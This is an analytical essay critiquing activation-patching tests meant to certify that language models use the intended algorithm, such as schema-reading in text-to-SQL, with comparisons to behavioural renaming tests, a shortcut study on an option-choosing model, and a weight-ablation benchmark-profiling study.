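The mechanistic test uses 100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for one word in the schema, which is the right column name in the clean prompt and some other word in the corrupted one. The researchers measure the logit difference *d* between the right name and a wrong one, and calculate how much the change in the schema affects it:

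Δ = *d*(clean) − *d*(corrupted)

They then patch the residual stream at the changed word from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. For each layer, they calculate the share of the gap that the patch recovers, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

Negative values count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. Each prompt pair has to satisfy three rules:

- **R1, sensitivity:** the size of the gap, |Δ|, is at least 0.4.
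- **R2, recovery:** R1 holds, and patching at the best layer recovers at least 90% of the gap.
- **R3, reuse:** R1 and R2 hold, and the layer that most often gives high recovery across all the pairs also recovers at least 90% on this one.

Suppose a request asks for prices, the clean schema has a column called "price", and the corrupted schema has "brand" instead. Let *d* be the logit for "price" minus the logit for "brand", and suppose it is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. The gap is 1.5, so the pair satisfies R1. Patching gives these (invented) results:

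| Layer patched | *d* after the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 93% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% |

Layer 1 recovers (1.9 − 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or 93%, of the gap, so the pair satisfies R2. If layer 1 is also the most common high-recovery layer across the 100 pairs, it satisfies R3 and passes the test, but it fails if the most common one is layer 2.

### The pass rates

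Habibi and colleagues used five kinds of replacement word, with 20 pairs of each. Some replacements were synonyms and others were unrelated words, and only some of the words had appeared as column names in training.

| Words exchanged | Example | Trained with schemas | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, both column names | price, cost | 55% | 25% |
| Synonyms, neither a column name | mouse, rat | 80% | 45% |
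| Unrelated, both column names | price, brand | 75% | 70% |
| Unrelated, neither a column name | mouse, car | 95% | 85% |
| Unrelated, one a column name | price, rat | 75% | 70% |
| All pairs | | 76% | 59% |

They conclude that their test distinguishes the models better than accuracy does, because the pass rates differ by 17 percentage points and field accuracy by only about 5. But this depends on the measure of accuracy, since exact match differs by 22 points (94.0% compared with 72.1%) when each model is tested in the condition it trained in. The differences within categories are also uncertain, because each category has only 20 pairs, so 75% and 70% differ by one pair.

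The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much more the schema-trained model responds to a changed schema. In the text, the average gap is 1.88 for that model and 0.65 for the other, a difference of 1.23. The results table gives an overall difference of 0.93. For exchanges like "price" and "rat", the text gives 2.35 and the table 0.77. The pass rates agree with their category averages, so the inconsistency may not affect them.

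### Why a model that never saw a schema passes

The 59% is a bigger problem than the inconsistent figures. A test for schema use should almost always fail a model that learned to write SQL without schemas, but this test passes that model more than half the time. The rules suggest several reasons.

R1 is a behavioural test, since it compares only outputs, and its threshold is low. A change of 0.4 in the logit difference multiplies the odds between two names by about 1.5, which often isn't enough to change the answer. In the worked example, the model still gives "price" the higher logit when that column is no longer in the schema, yet the pair passes all three rules. Language models also tend to assign higher probability to words already in the prompt. Putting "price" in the schema could therefore raise its logit even if the model never matches the request to the schema, which might be how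 the model without schema training passes so often.

The absolute value in R1 is another weakness. If Δ were −1.5, the model would be less likely to choose the right name when the schema contained it, the opposite of what a correct method should do. The pair would still satisfy R1, and it could also satisfy R2, because recovery is measured in whichever direction the gap goes. Habibi and colleagues define R1 with the absolute value but later state the threshold as Δ > 0.4, so it is unclear how they scored such cases.

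R2 does use the model's activations, but it may be impossible to fail. The two prompts differ in a single word. Before layer 0, the residual stream at that word contains only the word and its position, so patching in the clean activation there turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. Recovery is then 100% whatever algorithm the network uses. Patching after layer 0 is a slightly harder test because that layer has already passed information about the wrong word to later positions, but it still restores most of the original input.

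The paper doesn't specify whether the patches go in before or after each layer, but the results suggest that it was probably before. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the 76 pairs that the schema-trained model passed. The published version of TinyStories-33M has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, so the remaining 11% would belong to layer 3. A patch after layer 3 could not affect the answer, because no later layer could carry information from the schema to the end of the prompt. If the patches did go in before each layer, every pair that satisfied R1 also satisfied R2, and the pass rates may reflect little more than R1.

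The 89% is also weak evidence for a localised circuit, because three of the four layers would account for 75% of the passes if they were spread evenly. Habibi and colleagues contrast it with 34% for the model trained without schemas, but that figure is for a single layer. In the schema-trained model, the most common layer could account for as little as 30%.

A better version of R2 would patch a position where the two prompts contain the same word. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches both the words that differ and the last token before the answer, and it includes a negative control for effects that come only from a token's position. The last token is the same in both prompts, so its vector can differ only after earlier layers have moved information there. If patching it restores the answer from layer 2 onwards, for instance, the information arrives at roughly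 layer 2.

R2 also checks only whether a patch is sufficient to restore the preference. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps through a model to find where something might happen, from confirmatory patching, which tests a specific circuit by corrupting everything outside it. R2 is exploratory because it keeps the best result from a sweep, but Habibi and colleagues use it to support a verdict.

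### Simpler tests with a clearer result

The accuracy table already contains a better test. When Habibi and colleagues withheld the schema, the model trained without schemas got 93.5% of the names and 72.1% of whole queries right, while the model trained with them got 40.4% and 0.0%. Anyone who can prompt the models could run this test, and a single correct query without a schema would be strong evidence that a model didn't need one.

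Withholding the schema doesn't show that the other model uses it correctly, though. The model might fail partly because it has never seen a prompt in that format. Format matters, since adding a schema reduced the exact-match score of the model trained without schemas from 72.1% to 10.4%, even though the schema contained the right names. A fairer behavioural test would keep the format, rename a column in the schema, and check whether the query uses the new name.

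Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, applied a similar test to Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses among several options. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a sentence describing when it applies. The intended algorithm is to choose by the descriptions, but the model could take a shortcut and go by the names. In 951 questions, the researchers moved every name onto another option's description and checked which option the model picked.

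Two fine-tuned versions of Laya had nearly equal accuracy on the original questions, 86.4% and 87.5%. After the swap, the first followed the name on 58.8% of the questions and the second on 10.9%. The second had trained partly on examples with altered names, including names moved onto the wrong descriptions. The two models differed by 48 percentage points on this behavioural test, compared with 17 on the SQL pass rates.

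Khan and colleagues then examined the models' activations. Laya reads each option's score at a marker token, so they blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. On 320 sampled questions, this reduced the first version's use of the shortcut from 66.9% to 16.2%, while its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. Restoring the markers' original vectors from layer 16 onwards also undid the effect of the swap. The marker tokens are the same before and after the swap, so this test avoids R2's problem.

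In the internal tests, models trained on altered names followed the names on 56–58% of the questions when Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions. Training had therefore left the shortcut in place, but the descriptions usually outweighed it. A developer who knew this might expect the shortcut to return on unfamiliar material. Another model trained the same way did follow names more often on new kinds of question (27.3%) than on familiar ones (9.2%).

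These results come from synthetic questions and a single architecture. The researchers wrote down numerical predictions before running the experiments, and nine of the 12 they could score were wrong. For example, they expected the model to read the names in the first third of the network, but it did so in the middle. If they had written the predictions afterwards, their account would have looked much more certain than it was.

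### Scoring benchmarks by the abilities they draw on

Habibi and colleagues support their criticism of benchmarks by citing *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025), another attempt to turn internal evidence into a score. Kim, Shim and colleagues tried to measure which abilities a benchmark requires, instead of relying on its label. They chose ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, and used a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each.

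They then looked for the weights that matter most for each ability. They estimated a weight's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. For each ability, they set the most important 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The ability impact score is the share of the model's above-chance performance that it loses:

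score = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − chance)

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 75% to 70%, the score is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.10.

The study mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that every benchmark drew on several abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the weights for factual knowledge had a larger effect (0.091) than removing those for quantitative reasoning (0.060). LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on the weights for temporal reasoning and common sense (0.033 each) than on those for deduction (0.019). The two programming benchmarks showed most of the largest effects, up to 0.33.

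These results could mean that GSM8K tests factual knowledge more than its label suggests, or that the weights labelled "factual knowledge" do many other things, including reading the question. Kim and colleagues had experts match the questions to abilities, and they chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, but this validates the questions and not the weights. A better control would remove the same number of weights, chosen either at random or because they matter for text in general, and compare the damage.

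Kim and colleagues also report that three models had similar profiles, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they use 0.5 as a reference line. That line is low, because two unrelated profiles of ten random numbers would usually score well above it.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0% after the researchers removed the weights for recalling details from a passage. Chance accuracy is zero, so the formula gives a score of 0.33, but the paper's table lists 0.088. The paper also describes a gain of one or two percentage points on LogiQA after removing supposedly irrelevant abilities, but its own scores imply a gain of at most about 0.7 points.

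A benchmark profile would not show that a model uses the intended algorithm, even if its numbers were accurate. A model that solves mathematics problems by matching them to familiar templates would probably also depend on weights that matter for quantitative questions.

### What a usable test would need

Habibi and colleagues want future benchmarks to require "mechanism certification" alongside accuracy, especially for high-stakes uses. They acknowledge that their rules aren't ready for this, partly because they have no principled way to set the thresholds, and they call for control tasks with known mechanisms. They also warn that patching can put a model into unusual states and restore an answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. For complex tasks without a clear algorithm, they expect the rules to be hard to write.

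Their proposal is falsifiable, which meets one of Lee and colleagues' three demands. They were also right to include a model trained without schemas, because it shows how easily such a model can pass.

To calibrate the test, researchers would need many models with known mechanisms. Models trained without schemas can serve as examples of the shortcut. Good examples of the intended algorithm are harder to get, because training with schemas doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a small model on requests that contained the exact column names, it took those names from the request and used the schema only for the table name. Researchers could more safely invent new column names for every training example, so that memorising them would be useless, and keep those names out of the request. They could also build networks that follow a known algorithm by design.

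The thresholds should come from one group of these models and the error rates from another. Habibi and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that the schema-trained model's pass rate was always 10 to 20 percentage points higher. The difference is therefore fairly stable, but an evaluator with a single unfamiliar model needs to know what pass rate is high enough. At the reported rates, one passed pair multiplies the odds that the model was trained with schemas by only 0.76 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.3.

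The most important error rate is the false-pass rate, the share of models using a shortcut that pass the test. Testing more prompts on the same two models can't measure it, because another model might behave differently. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test at least 59 independently trained shortcut models and find that none pass, since 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is less than 0.05. This is feasible for small models, which Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned in about an hour each on two GPUs, so 59 would take about two and a half days. The result would apply only to models and shortcuts like those in the sample, and repeating the test with frontier models would take far more compute.

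An evaluator should also compare the mechanistic test with the best behavioural test available, which for SQL is probably to rename columns and see whether the queries change. The evaluator could use each test to predict which models will fail on databases with unfamiliar column names. If the renaming test predicts these failures equally well, there is little reason to seek access to activations. The mechanistic test would be worth using if it also identified models that pass the renaming test but still contain the shortcut, as Laya did, and if those models later failed more often than the others.
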